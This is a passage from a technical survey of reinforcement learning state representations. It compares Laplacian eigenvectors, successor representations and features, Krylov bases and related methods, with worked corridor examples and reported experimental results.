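If the corridor pays +1 at both ends and −1 in the two middle states, the reward is a multiple of the third eigenvector. This eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 under P, so the value function equals the reward. An agent that keeps only the two smoothest eigenvectors predicts 0 everywhere. Le Lan and colleagues show that this is close to the general worst case, since with k singular vectors of the successor representation as features, the reward that causes the largest error lies roughly along the next one.

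A reward in a single state is more common and less damaging. On an open 15 by 15 grid with a reward in one corner, the 20 smoothest of the 225 eigenvectors capture only 24% of the reward's squared length. But for γ close to 1, they capture about 98% of the squared length of the part of the value function that varies between states. The features can therefore represent the value function well even when they represent the reward badly, which matters for zero-shot agents because they act on the projected reward.

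*The Laplacian Keyboard* bounds the effect of this projection. The optimal values for the true reward r and for its projection onto k eigenvectors differ in any state by at most

√(rᵀLr/λ_{k+1}) / (1 − γ),

where λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … are, from here on, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian L. For a reward in state 4 of the corridor, k = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 7.1 and the largest actual difference is 3.2. As the last section showed, this error costs the agent nothing, whereas for a reward in state 2 the agent walks past it.

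### Should the features depend on the reward?

Petrik (2007), in *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, attributed the success of proto-value functions to the link between the Laplacian's eigenvalues and the value function. Petrik also compared proto-value functions with bases that include the reward. The simplest is the Krylov basis, made of the vectors r, Pr, P²r and so on from the series for V. An augmented Krylov basis adds a few smooth eigenvectors, and in Petrik's experiments it could significantly outperform the Laplacian basis in speed and quality.

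The corridor shows why the mixture helps. These are the best possible fits to V for a reward in state 4 and γ = 0.9:

| features | error as a share of V |
|---|---|
| two smoothest eigenvectors | 10% |
| r, Pr | 45% |
| three smoothest eigenvectors | 3.1% |
| r, Pr, P²r | 29% |
| two smoothest eigenvectors and r | 1.7% |

The Krylov basis does badly alone because r, Pr and P²r are all zero in state 1, so the agent predicts a value of 0 there when the true value is 1.53. The eigenvectors extend over the whole corridor but smooth out the jump in value near the reward. Adding r to them corrects most of that error.

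In a four-room grid, Le Lan and colleagues found that, with enough features, the reward-based basis alone approximated the value function better than singular vectors of the successor representation. They also explain why adding eigenvectors can require more data. An agent learns its weights from a limited sample of states, and the sample it needs grows with what they call the effective dimension, which lies between the number of features and the number of states. The effective dimension is high when some state's value depends on features whose weights few other states help estimate.

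A 20-by-20 grid and the same grid with its opposite edges joined have almost identical eigenvalues, so their truncation errors should be similar. But the joined grid has the lowest possible effective dimension, and regression from 300 sampled states worked significantly better on it.

### A bound that depends on connectivity

Giorgi and colleagues give one bound that covers both truncation and imperfect learning of the eigenvectors. Instead of discounting, they subtract the agent's long-run average reward from every reward to get a centred reward r̄. The value function is then the solution of v = r̄ + Pv whose average is zero. For a reward in state 4 of the corridor, the average reward is 1/4 and v = (−1.25, −0.75, 0.25, 1.75).

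Their Laplacian is L = I − (P + P*)/2, where P* describes the same process run backwards in time. This makes the theorem valid for any policy whose random process can reach every state and does not cycle with a fixed period. If an agent fits v as well as possible with k learned features, the error is at most

‖r̄‖/√(λ₂λ_{k+1}) + ‖v‖√(2ε/(λ_{k+1} − λ_k)).

The bars denote a root mean square weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The first term bounds the truncation error. The second bounds the error added by learning the features with the graph drawing objective, where ε is the amount by which the learned features' objective value exceeds the minimum. The second term becomes infinite if λ_k = λ_{k+1}, because minimizing the objective then doesn't determine which of the two eigenvectors to keep. Giorgi and colleagues handle that case with a weaker bound that counts only the eigenvectors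 before the tie.

The eigenvalue λ₂ measures how well connected the environment is. The Cheeger inequality implies that a bottleneck makes λ₂ small and therefore the bound large.

In the corridor, the Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 0.293, 1 and 1.707, and ‖r̄‖ = 0.433. With k = 2 and exact eigenvectors, the bound is 0.433/√(0.293 × 1) = 0.80, while the true error is 0.26.

Most of this gap arises because the proof bounds the error using vᵀLv, which sums contributions from all eigenvectors, including those the agent keeps. Here 83% of vᵀLv comes from the second eigenvector, which the features represent exactly. If P is symmetric, a simpler argument works. The component of v along each omitted eigenvector is the reward's component divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the error is at most ‖r̄‖/λ_{k+1}. This bound is 0.43 and doesn't involve λ₂. The simpler argument fails when P is not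 symmetric, because P can then map a kept eigenvector to a vector with a component along an omitted one.

### Do bottlenecks hurt?

Put a heavy door between states 2 and 3 that opens on only one attempt in ten. With the same reward and the same two features, the numbers become:

| | open corridor | heavy door |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ | 0.293 | 0.048 |
| λ₃ | 1 | 1 |
| bound | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| true error | 0.26 | 0.34 |
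| size of v | 1.15 | 5.53 |

The bound rises by a factor of 2.5 and the true error by a factor of 1.3, but relative to the size of v, the error falls from 23% to 6%. Because of the door, the difference between the two sides is the most important fact about the value function, and the second eigenvector represents that difference. This behaviour made proto-value functions attractive in the two-room grid.

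Bottlenecks are a problem when there are more of them than the features can represent. An environment of ten nearly separate rooms has ten eigenvalues close to zero, including that of the constant vector. An agent with five features omits some of the corresponding eigenvectors, and the omitted components of the value function are large because each is divided by a tiny eigenvalue. With a symmetric P, the relevant eigenvalue is therefore λ_{k+1}, the smallest one whose eigenvector is omitted.

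Giorgi and colleagues tested their bound on 15-by-15 grids with 1 to 50 randomly placed walls, keeping 20 eigenvectors and averaging over five seeds. The error rose with the number of walls for both exact and learned eigenvectors. It also rose on 10-by-10 grids for five goal positions. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't establish that λ₂ is responsible, because λ₂₁ tends to fall along with λ₂. Each new wall removes a non-negative term from xᵀLx, so no eigenvalue can rise.

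In a further test, they replaced each move, with probability η, by a jump to a random cell:

| η | λ₂ | error, exact eigenvectors | error, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.172 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

As connectivity rises, the errors fall in absolute terms, but the value function shrinks faster, so the features fit it less well. In an open grid, random jumps raise the eigenvalues but leave the eigenvectors unchanged, so the exact features are the same in every row. Without jumps, the error is about 9% of the size of v. At η = 0.9 it is about 68%, because the values then depend almost entirely on the next reward and have lost their smooth shape.

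The first row also shows that imperfect learning can matter more than truncation. The value function there has a size of about 1.92, so an error of 1.81 means the learned features captured almost none of it. The bound's second term may explain this, because the gap between λ₂₀ and λ₂₁ in the open grid is only 0.018, so the term exceeds the size of v once the learned features miss the minimum of the objective by about 0.5%.

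### Features that fit the values but make learning diverge

So far we have assumed that the agent finds the best weights for its features. Temporal-difference learning may fail to find them, even if the features can represent the value function exactly.

Suppose an agent learns the values of always stepping right in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and rewards (−0.8, −1.6, −3.2, 0.8). The values are (1, 2, 4, 8). The agent has one feature equal to these values, so the correct weight is 1, but the weight starts slightly too high, at 1 + δ. An update in state 3 compares the prediction 4(1 + δ) with the target −3.2 + 0.9 × 8(1 + δ) = 4 + 7.2δ. The target is higher, so the update raises the weight. Updates in the four states change the weight in proportion to 0.8δ, 3.2δ, 12.8δ and −6.4δ, respectively. These sum to 10.4δ, so if the agent updates all four states equally often, the weight keeps moving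 away from 1.

An agent that follows the policy spends nearly all its time in state 4, where the update corrects the error. The problem arises in off-policy learning, where an agent learns about one policy from data generated by another. In this example, the data are the rightward steps of a random walk.

*Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Bellemare, 2020) identifies which features make temporal-difference learning stable for a fixed policy. With small enough steps, learning converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A, the matrix from least-squares policy iteration averaged over the data, have positive real parts. This condition depends on the choice of basis but not on the reward. Two sets of features that span the same space can differ in stability, so the features need to be uncorrelated and of equal size under the data.

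With such scaling, features that span an invariant subspace of P are always stable. Temporal-difference learning tends to find these subspaces when it predicts visits to every state. On such a subspace, the error in the values comes only from the part of the reward that the features can't represent, which is consistent with a 2008 result by Ronald Parr and colleagues that Ghosh and Bellemare cite. The top singular vectors of M give low approximation errors but aren't guaranteed to be stable. Laplacian features are stable with on-policy data. With off-policy data, some eigenvalues of the symmetrised transition matrix can exceed 1/γ, and an agent that keeps only the corresponding eigenvectors always diverges. Discarding those eigenvectors restores stability, but the agent loses the information they represent.

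Ghosh and Bellemare checked this in a four-room grid of 104 states, evaluating a nearly optimal policy from a random policy's data:

- Singular vectors of M had low error but were unstable for most small numbers of features.
- The Krylov basis and a perpendicular version of it had the same error, but their stability differed drastically.
- The stable Laplacian features lost information about the reward that adding more features did not recover.
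- A perpendicular basis of invariant subspaces (the Schur basis) was stable and accurate, but estimating it took about ten times as much data as the other bases.

The orthogonal Krylov basis did well on all three criteria, but the agent has to know the reward to construct it. Ghosh and Bellemare also trained small networks to predict either future rewards or their own next features, and both kinds of network learned stable features. Ghosh and Bellemare leave open what happens when the policy keeps changing or when the features and values are trained together.

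### Putting the reward into the representation

One remedy builds the reward into the successor representation itself. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study the default representation, which comes from earlier work in neuroscience. Its matrix form is

Z = (diag(e^(−r/c)) − P)⁻¹,

where P belongs to a fixed default policy, c is a positive constant, and every reward before the end of an episode is negative. The entry Z(s, s′) adds up all paths from s to s′, each weighted by its probability times e^(R/c), where R is the total reward along it. In the successor representation the corresponding weight is γ raised to the number of steps.

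If every reward equals r, then Z = gM, where M is the successor representation with discount g = e^(r/c), so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, as Tse and colleagues prove. With their setting c = 1.3, a reward of −1 per step corresponds to a discount of 0.46. A tile with a reward of −20 multiplies the weight of any path through it by about 0.0000002, so it acts almost like a wall in Z.

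The test used four small grids where the shortest route crosses bad tiles. An agent that received extra reward for moving along the top eigenvector of Z learned to go around them, and over 50 runs it did significantly better than agents that used the successor representation or no extra reward. The agent received the eigenvectors in advance, so the test leaves out the effort of learning them. In grids without bad tiles, Z and the successor representation performed about the same.

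In a separate test, an agent earned a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, with unfamiliarity measured by the size of each state's row in Z. On RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem, its total reward was 2,964,000 with this bonus, 1,206,000 with a bonus based on the successor representation, and 25,000 with no bonus. On a second problem, the confidence intervals were too wide to tell which representation did better.

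These experiments measure exploration and guidance, not how well a few eigenvectors of Z approximate a value function, so they don't show that the default representation reduces truncation error. The default representation also gives up flexibility, because after training an agent can compute the best policy for new rewards at the end states, but a change to any other reward changes Z. The best policy is best only under an objective that penalizes departures from the default policy. Tse and colleagues report numerical problems from the exponentials, and they tested only small environments.

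### Switching between policies to leave the span

The other remedy keeps the truncated features and changes how the agent uses them. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado train universal successor features on Laplacian eigenvectors, so that each weight vector w has its own policy. A second network, the meta-policy, then learns from the real reward to choose a new w every five steps.

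When the reward is in state 2 of the corridor, no single w over the two smoothest eigenvectors gives an optimal policy, because each w's policy heads for one end and stays there. An agent that could change w at every step could go right in state 1 and left in state 3, which is optimal and is the behaviour that generalized policy improvement also produced. Because its weights depend on the state, this combined policy need not be optimal for any reward in the span.

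The tests used four tasks each for the simulated cheetah, quadruped and walker, with 30 runs per setting. This table shows the average improvement over the zero-shot policy, in per cent, after 200,000 steps of practice with the reward:

| body | 1 eigenvector | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | 14,701 | 219 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| quadruped | 0 | −8 | 3 | 23 | 26 |
| walker | 1,399 | 393 | 447 | 59 | 72 |

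The largest percentage gains mostly reflect very low zero-shot scores. One cheetah task improved by 25,129%, and scores can't exceed 1,000, so its zero-shot score must have been below 4. The walker's gains at 20 and 50 eigenvectors are more convincing because the zero-shot policy was already reasonable there. On the quadruped, a single eigenvector that tracks torso height gave the best zero-shot scores, so switching could add little.

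The comparison also gives the meta-policy an advantage, since the zero-shot agent gets only 10,000 states labelled with rewards and no practice. With 50 eigenvectors, the meta-policy's average return over the 200,000 steps was 1.3 times that of TD3 learning each task from scratch for the cheetah, 3.5 times for the quadruped and 2.0 times for the walker. With one eigenvector, it was lower for the cheetah and the walker. These ratios don't count the pre-training data.

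The method sometimes performs worse than its zero-shot policy, although that policy is among its choices. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute this to exploration and suggest starting the meta-policy from the zero-shot weights. They also propose features at several scales, which could represent local rewards more compactly.

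## Which differences between environments can these features not register?

An agent that keeps all the eigenvectors has no truncation error, because a complete set can represent any value function. But two environments with different value functions can have exactly the same eigenvectors. An agent that moves from one to the other has the same features in both, so it has to relearn its weights from the reward. Below, λ is again an eigenvalue of P, and 1 − λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the Laplacian.

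### How likely a move is to succeed

In Mahadevan and Maggioni's two-room grid, each move succeeded with probability 0.9, but they gave every observed transition an edge of weight 1. If moves had succeeded only half the time, an agent that wandered long enough would have produced the same graph and features. The heavy door from the last section, which opens on one attempt in ten, gets the same edge as an open doorway.

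Weighting the edges by probability solves the problem of the door by changing the corridor's second eigenvector from (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65) to (−0.52, −0.47, 0.47, 0.52), which is nearly constant on each side of the door. But weights don't help if moves fail equally often everywhere. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The transition matrix becomes P_p = (1 − p)I + pP. If Pe = λe, then P_p e = (1 − p + pλ)e, so e is still an eigenvector, and only its Laplacian eigenvalue changes, from 1 − λ to p(1 − λ).

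The values do change:

(I − γP_p)⁻¹ = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) · (I − γ′P)⁻¹, with γ′ = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

A slippery floor has the same effect as a lower discount, apart from a constant factor. For p = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, the equivalent discount γ′ is 0.82. With a reward in state 4 of the corridor, slipping changes the values from (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97) to (1.03, 1.49, 2.60, 4.88), because the agent takes longer both to reach the reward and to leave it.

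Slipping does change the Laplacian eigenvalues. It multiplies each one by p, so an agent that knows the old eigenvalues can work out p from a single new one and recompute all its successor features. This requires accurate estimates, but the first three non-zero eigenvalues that Gomez and colleagues' network learned for a four-room grid were all about 20% too low. A 20% chance of failing to move would lower the eigenvalues by the same proportion, so an agent could not tell from these estimates alone whether the floor was slippery or the network was inaccurate.

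The left singular vectors of the successor representation M register slipping only when P is not symmetric. In that case they depend on the discount, and hence on p.

### Which way a move goes

Let ρ(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s. The time-reversed chain has the transition matrix

P*(s, s′) = ρ(s′)P(s′, s)/ρ(s),

which is the probability that an agent now in s was in s′ one step earlier. The Laplacian for general transitions is L = I − (P + P*)/2. A chain and its reversal spend the same share of time in each state, and reversing twice restores the original chain. Both therefore have the same L and the same features.

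Take three states on a cycle, where the agent always moves clockwise, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The reversed chain moves anticlockwise. Averaging the two gives a random walk that goes either way with probability 1/2. All three environments have the Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, with the same eigenvectors, but their values differ. With a reward of 1 in state 1 and γ = 0.9, they are:

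| movement | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise | 3.69 | 2.99 | 3.32 |
| anticlockwise | 3.69 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| either way at random | 3.79 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

An agent that computes successor features from the Laplacian's eigenvalues, as φᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ), predicts the last row in all three environments. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is exact for the averaged walk but only approximate for the real policy.

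Averaging the clockwise and anticlockwise steps loses the direction. Let x = (1, −0.5, −0.5) and y = (0, 0.87, −0.87). A clockwise step turns x into −0.5x − 0.87y, and an anticlockwise step turns it into −0.5x + 0.87y. The average is −0.5x, because the y terms cancel. An agent can keep the direction by storing a small matrix K that describes how one step turns each feature into a combination of all the features, PΦ = ΦK. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that the successor features are then Φ(I − γK)⁻¹, without averaging the two directions. This works only if the features span an invariant subspace of P, which is hard to estimate when P is not symmetric. Ghosh and Bellemare describe a procedure that repeatedly applies P to the features and makes them perpendicular again. It is guaranteed to converge only if the eigenvalues it keeps are larger in size than those it drops. On this cycle all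 three eigenvalues have size 1, so with two features the procedure may never converge.

Singular vectors preserve the direction of transitions in some environments. In the three-state chain from the section on predicting successors, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 2 or 3, and state 3 leads to state 1. Leaving out the constant vector, the smoothest Laplacian eigenvector is (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for both the chain and its reversal. With γ = 0.9, the corresponding left singular vector of M is about (−0.37, 1, −0.63) for the chain and (−0.63, 1, −0.37) for its reversal. On the cycle, however, the left singular vectors don't distinguish the two directions. They are the eigenvectors of MMᵀ, which equals ((1 + γ²)I − γ(P + Pᵀ))⁻¹ because PᵀP = I, and this matrix is the same in both directions.

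Separate forward and backward networks also work on the cycle, because F(s) · B(s′) can be 3.32 for visits from state 1 to state 2 and 2.99 for visits from 2 to 1, whereas the inner product of a single set of features is the same both ways. But the agent has to keep both networks, since F alone may not record the cycle's direction. One exact solution sets F to one indicator per state and puts all of M into B, so F is identical for the clockwise and anticlockwise cycles. For γ near 1, Ollivier's optimal features also come from a sum over both directions of time, so a process and its reversal have the same features.

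### What the directed Laplacian keeps

Ignoring direction hurts value approximation because values can jump between neighbouring states, as Johns and Mahadevan (2007) point out in *Constructing Basis Functions from Directed Graphs for Value Function Approximation*. On a one-way ring of 20 states with a reward of 1 in one of them and γ = 0.9, the value is 1.14 at the reward and 0.15 in the next state, where the agent must travel round the ring to reach the reward again. The five smoothest eigenvectors miss 49% of the part of the value function that varies between states, compared with 36% if the agent moves either way at random.

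The usual remedy is Fan Chung's directed Laplacian,

D_ρ − (D_ρP + PᵀD_ρ)/2,

where D_ρ is the diagonal matrix of the shares ρ(s). Despite its name, this matrix is symmetric. The weight between two states is half the total traffic between them, in both directions. Its advantage over a graph of zeros and ones is that it includes the amount of traffic, and the direction of a move matters only through its effect on where the agent spends its time. On the one-way ring, all edges carry the same traffic, so the directed Laplacian gives the same features as for the two-way ring.

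Its advantage in the grid with one-way doors was therefore probably due to the traffic. Mahadevan and Maggioni also report apparent improvements on the inverted pendulum.

### A correction to published formulas

The P* in the Laplacian is easy to get wrong. Giorgi and colleagues found incorrect general formulas in two papers. Gomez and colleagues wrote I − (P + Pᵀ)/2, and Touati and colleagues wrote I − (PD_ρ⁻¹ + D_ρ⁻¹Pᵀ)/2. The rows of a Laplacian must sum to zero, because a constant vector doesn't change along any transition, but in general the rows of these matrices don't.

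Two states are enough to see the problem. Suppose the agent leaves state 1 with probability 1/2 and state 2 with probability 1/4, so it spends a third of its time in state 1. A two-state chain is its own reversal, so the correct Laplacian is I − P:

| formula | row 1 | row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| correct, I − (P + P*)/2 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| I − (P + Pᵀ)/2 | 0.5, −0.375 | −0.375, 0.25 |
| I − (PD_ρ⁻¹ + D_ρ⁻¹Pᵀ)/2 | −0.5, −0.75 | −0.75, −0.125 |

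The matrix in the middle row has an eigenvalue of −0.02, but a smoothness score can't be negative. The formula in the last row appears to come from Wu and colleagues' 2018 paper, where it is correct because every sum over states is weighted by ρ. Written as an ordinary matrix, it lacks those weights.

Giorgi and colleagues think the mistakes had no consequences. Both papers mainly concern the symmetric case, and Gomez and colleagues also give a correct general version in their appendix. If the policy visits all states equally often, all three formulas have the same eigenvectors. The networks also never use the formula. They train on sampled transitions, which appear as often as the policy produces them, so the samples already include the weights.

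### Whether the agent's choice matters

Under a uniformly random policy, the usual corridor has the same P as one where a coin toss decides the direction whatever the agent chooses. The two therefore have the same eigenvectors, eigenvalues, singular vectors and successor representation. But with a reward in state 4, the best achievable values are (7.29, 8.10, 9, 10) if the agent decides and (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97) if the coin does. The features have to include the action to distinguish the two corridors, because any decomposition of P gives the same result for both.

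Mahadevan and Maggioni copied the state features once for each action, so the agent has to learn the effects of its actions from the reward. This works if the agent fits action values, but not if it fits only the immediate reward and calculates the long-run values with a formula. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues prove that in the second case, an action that never leads directly to the goal gets zero weights, so its value is 0 in every state. If the goal is state 4, stepping left has this problem. In a maze, if the goal has walls on two sides, two of the four actions have a value of 0 everywhere.

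A better approach is to build the graph from pairs of states and actions, as Osentoski and Mahadevan (2007) did in *Learning State-Action Basis Functions for Hierarchical MDPs*. In the on-policy version, an edge joins (s, a) to (s′, a′) if the agent took a in s, arrived in s′ and then took a′. The off-policy version joins (s, a) to every action available in s′. With the off-policy graph and the averaged Laplacian, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector for the corridor is:

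| | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 | state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent decides, step left | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| agent decides, step right | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| coin decides, either action | −0.46 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

When the agent controls its direction, stepping right has the higher entry in every state, so a single positive weight on this feature makes the agent walk right. If a coin flip sets the direction instead, the two actions have identical features, as they should.

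Osentoski and Mahadevan report that their features worked better than state features in tasks where actions can last several steps. According to Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, far fewer of these features were also needed to approximate action values than when state features were copied for each action. They require a larger graph, however, with four times as many nodes if there are four actions. Such graphs are also highly directional, as Mahadevan and Maggioni note, so averaging the two directions distorts the transitions more than it does on a graph of states.

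Atari has too many screens for such a graph. Lintunen and Machado instead learn the Laplacian features with an encoder that is also trained to help predict the action taken. The prediction loss can reach zero in the corridor where the agent decides, because each step reveals the action, but it can't fall below ln 2 (about 0.69) where the coin decides. This difference affects which details of the screen the encoder keeps, but the Laplacian loss is the same in both corridors. With exact states as input, the eigenvectors would still be identical.

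### What the policy does not do

An action that the policy never takes has no effect on P. If the agent always steps right, the features would be the same even if every step to the left led to a trapdoor.

Different combinations of policy and environment can also produce the same P when the agent tries every action. An agent that steps right with probability 3/4 in a calm corridor has the same P as one that chooses uniformly between left and right in a corridor where wind turns half of all left steps into right steps. Shehmar and colleagues therefore define the Laplacian with respect to a policy, not for an environment alone.

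One solution is to compute the features for a fixed reference policy, whatever the agent does. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues compared two ways of weighting the edges of their state-action graph. If each edge's weight is the number of times the agent made that transition, the features describe the agent's average behaviour, which in their maze concentrated on routes to the goal. If every observed transition gets a weight of 1, the features describe a uniform random walk once the agent has seen every transition. Weights of 1 gave better results over five seeds.

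Weights of 1 lose no information in that maze because moves there always succeed, but on a slippery floor they would not show how often moves fail. The method also treats an untried action as one that leaves the agent in place, so a door the agent has never tried has the same features as a locked one.

An agent can avoid hiding the failures by estimating the probability of each next state separately for every state and action, then averaging equally over the actions. It then distinguishes the two corridors, because the averaged probability of moving right is 3/4 in the windy one and 1/2 in the calm one. The agent needs enough attempts at every action in every state, which is hardest for the actions it usually avoids. Proto-value networks apply the same idea by averaging their predictions over all next actions.

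### Features of the transition probabilities themselves

Another option is to learn features of the probability p(s′ | s, a) before any policy enters. Wu and Li (2026), in *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, use separate networks for the state, the action and the next state, and approximate the probability as

p(s′ | s, a) ≈ Σ f_k(s) g_k(a) m_k(s′), summed over d components.

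The features of a state-action pair are the d products f_k(s)g_k(a). The networks learn by picking the true next state out of a set that also contains next states from other transitions, with varying amounts of noise added. The agent then freezes the features and learns its values and policy on top of them.

If the approximation is exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights w_k, so are the action values of every policy. Substituting the sum into Bellman's equation gives

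Q(s, a) = Σ f_k(s) g_k(a) · (w_k + γ Σ m_k(s′)V(s′)),

where the inner sum runs over next states. The policy affects only the term in brackets. Slipping, direction, control and wind all change p(s′ | s, a), so at least one of the three networks must change with them. It need not be one that the agent uses as features, though. On the clockwise and anticlockwise cycles, f can be one indicator per state in both cases, with the whole difference in m.

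Separating the state from the action saves data when the same movements recur under different actions. Wu and Li prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, with an exponent that depends on the larger of the state and action dimensions instead of their sum. But the separated form is restrictive, and needs five components to represent the corridor exactly, while a network that takes the state and action together can do so with four features, one for each next state. Wu and Li expect the separated form to fit poorly when contact with objects or coupling between limbs makes the effects of actions hard to separate from the state.

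In simulated control tasks, their method had the highest average return on all five tasks with at least 21 action dimensions, and it matched or exceeded a joint network on tasks with fewer. When the actuators changed, the state network could be reused and only the action network needed retraining. These agents learned with the real reward, so their returns measure how useful the features are for a known task.

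Another drawback, shared with other methods that factor P instead of M, is that the loss accounts for only one step ahead, so it doesn't favour the features that matter most for long-run values.

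## Do the features of deep networks reflect dynamics, or only how observations look?

Successor targets are sums over future states, so a network that predicts them exactly must have features that depend on the transitions. A network that learns from images never predicts them exactly, but it can partly predict them from appearance alone, because successive video frames look alike and convolutional layers give similar features to similar images even before training. Features that reflect only appearance can therefore seem to reflect the dynamics.

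The folded corridor shows how hard it is to tell whether features reflect dynamics or only how observations look. If the features are just the coordinates, each step of a walk from state 1 to state 4 covers a distance of 1, so successive states are always close together. Feature distance fails to match the number of steps only for states 1 and 4, whose coordinates are also 1 apart even though the wall puts them three steps apart.

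In small environments, networks can learn the dynamics. Networks trained on the weighted Laplacian loss recovered the eigenvectors almost perfectly from images of two grids, and those eigenvectors depend only on the transitions. But these networks saw every image many times. In Atari games and in robot control from camera images, researchers have no exact eigenvectors to compare with, so the evidence is indirect.

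### The same transitions with different sets

*Proto-Value Networks* compared two ways of choosing the sets of screens: random networks and a hash function. The hash function multiplies each pixel by a fixed random number, adds up the products and takes the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. A screen belongs to the set if the remainder is 0, so changing a single pixel can move it in or out. Both methods used the same recorded transitions and loss.

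The hash sets did much worse, although the paper still describes their features as better than random. The tabular theory doesn't predict this gap, because hash sets are close to arbitrary subsets of states, the kind of sets the paper's proof covers.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each screen belongs to a set with probability p, independently of all others, and the number of screens the agent might have reached doubles with every step. Chance differences between those screens average out, so the term for t steps ahead has a variance of γ²ᵗp(1 − p)/2ᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the current screen accounts for 51% of the target's variance, the next step for 25% and the one after for 12%. About half of what the network has to learn is therefore an arbitrary label for the current screen, and hardly any of it concerns the distant future. When a random network defines the set, similar screens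 tend to belong together, so the terms for many future steps deviate from their average in the same direction and don't cancel.

The ablation therefore shows that transitions and a successor loss are not enough to produce good features, and that much of the features' quality comes from the visual similarity built into the sets. It does not show how much the transitions add. A network that only learned which sets the current screen belongs to might do nearly as well.

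One hint that it wouldn't is that the median score fell when the researchers kept the sets but took the maximum over next actions. But the instability of learning with a maximum could also explain that drop.

### Plots of a single episode

The paper's other evidence is visual. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to plot the screens of one episode from each of several games, placing the points so that the distances between them match the distances between the screens' feature vectors as closely as possible. With proto-value networks, successive screens lay close together, which the researchers took as a sign that the features capture the dynamics.

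One episode is like the walk from state 1 to state 4. Most of its pairs of screens are close in both time and appearance, so features based only on appearance would pass the test. The informative pairs are screens that look alike but are many steps apart, or that look different but are one step apart, such as those before and after a change of level. However, the plots show that different training methods arranged the same screens differently, so the pixels alone don't determine the arrangement.

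### Comparison with the exact successor matrix

Chua and colleagues had a better reference for comparison, because their 2D mazes were small enough to compute the matrix M exactly. For every position and head direction, they calculated the rank correlation between the learned successor features and M, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. They did this before and after training, both when the agent saw only its surroundings and when it saw the whole maze.

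In a maze with a wall in the centre, training raised the correlation for their own agent from 0.24 to 0.32 with the partial view and from 0.11 to 0.33 with the full view. With the partial view, the untrained network already had three quarters of the final correlation, as one would expect if neighbouring positions, which have similar rows in M, also give similar views. The full view gives a clearer result because moving the agent changes only a few pixels of the image, and training triples an initially low correlation.

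| successor-feature agent | partial view, after training | full view, after training | full view, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues' own | 0.32 | 0.33 | +0.22 |
| perpendicular base features | 0.29 | 0.34 | +0.22 |
| own losses plus the usual successor loss | 0.34 | 0.26 | +0.16 |
| pre-trained without the task | 0.17 | 0.18 | +0.13 |
| image reconstruction | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| fixed random base features | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

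With the partial view, fixed random base features came within 0.03 of the main agent, a gap smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.08. With the full view, the agents fall into distinct groups, which is fairly good evidence that some losses put information related to M into the features and others don't. But the correlation is a poor guide to performance. With the partial view, the agent that added the usual successor loss had the highest correlation but learned unstably.

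A correlation of 0.33 is also weak, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what correlation straight-line distance in the maze would give. In the folded corridor, if we rank states by their straight-line closeness to each starting state, ignoring the wall, the average rank correlation with the rows of M is 0.79. The paper doesn't include a comparison with straight-line distance, which would have shown whether the learned features contain anything about the central wall.

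Chua and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct M from the successor features, and its errors were smallest with their own agent's features. But one indicator feature per state is enough to reconstruct M perfectly, because the decoder can store M in its own weights. A low error therefore means that the features identify the agent's state, but the decoder may have learned the dynamics itself.

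### Random features that beat learned ones

If features should reflect the dynamics, training them on the dynamics ought to help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, found the opposite in one test. Their agent learns which discounted sums of base features can follow each state in the recorded data. Given a reward, it picks the sum with the highest value and takes an action that leads towards it. They tried several kinds of base features on a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze:

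| base features | return |
|---|---|
| random Fourier features | 631 |
| trained to predict the next state | 402 |
| plain random features | 382 |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 376 |

Random Fourier features are the outputs of an untrained network passed through sines and cosines. The agent used 128 of them. Its return was 561 with 64 features and 295 with 32.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that the trained features overfit their own training objective and can express fewer rewards. The reward in this task supports that explanation. It equals exp(−d²/20), where d is the straight-line distance to the goal, so it is a smooth bump that does not depend on the walls. Sines and cosines of the state fit such a bump well. Laplacian eigenvectors change sharply across a wall, where the reward barely changes.

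The result is consistent with the theory of successor features. In the formula Ψ = MΦ, the base features Φ only have to express the reward, and the dynamics enter through M, which this agent learns separately. So the experiment is evidence that base features don't need to reflect the dynamics, but it doesn't test whether learned successor features do. It also covers only one maze, with the robot's body state as input instead of images. How the agent used the features mattered about as much as the features themselves, since universal successor features built on random Fourier features scored only 394 in the same maze.

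### Successor features from images

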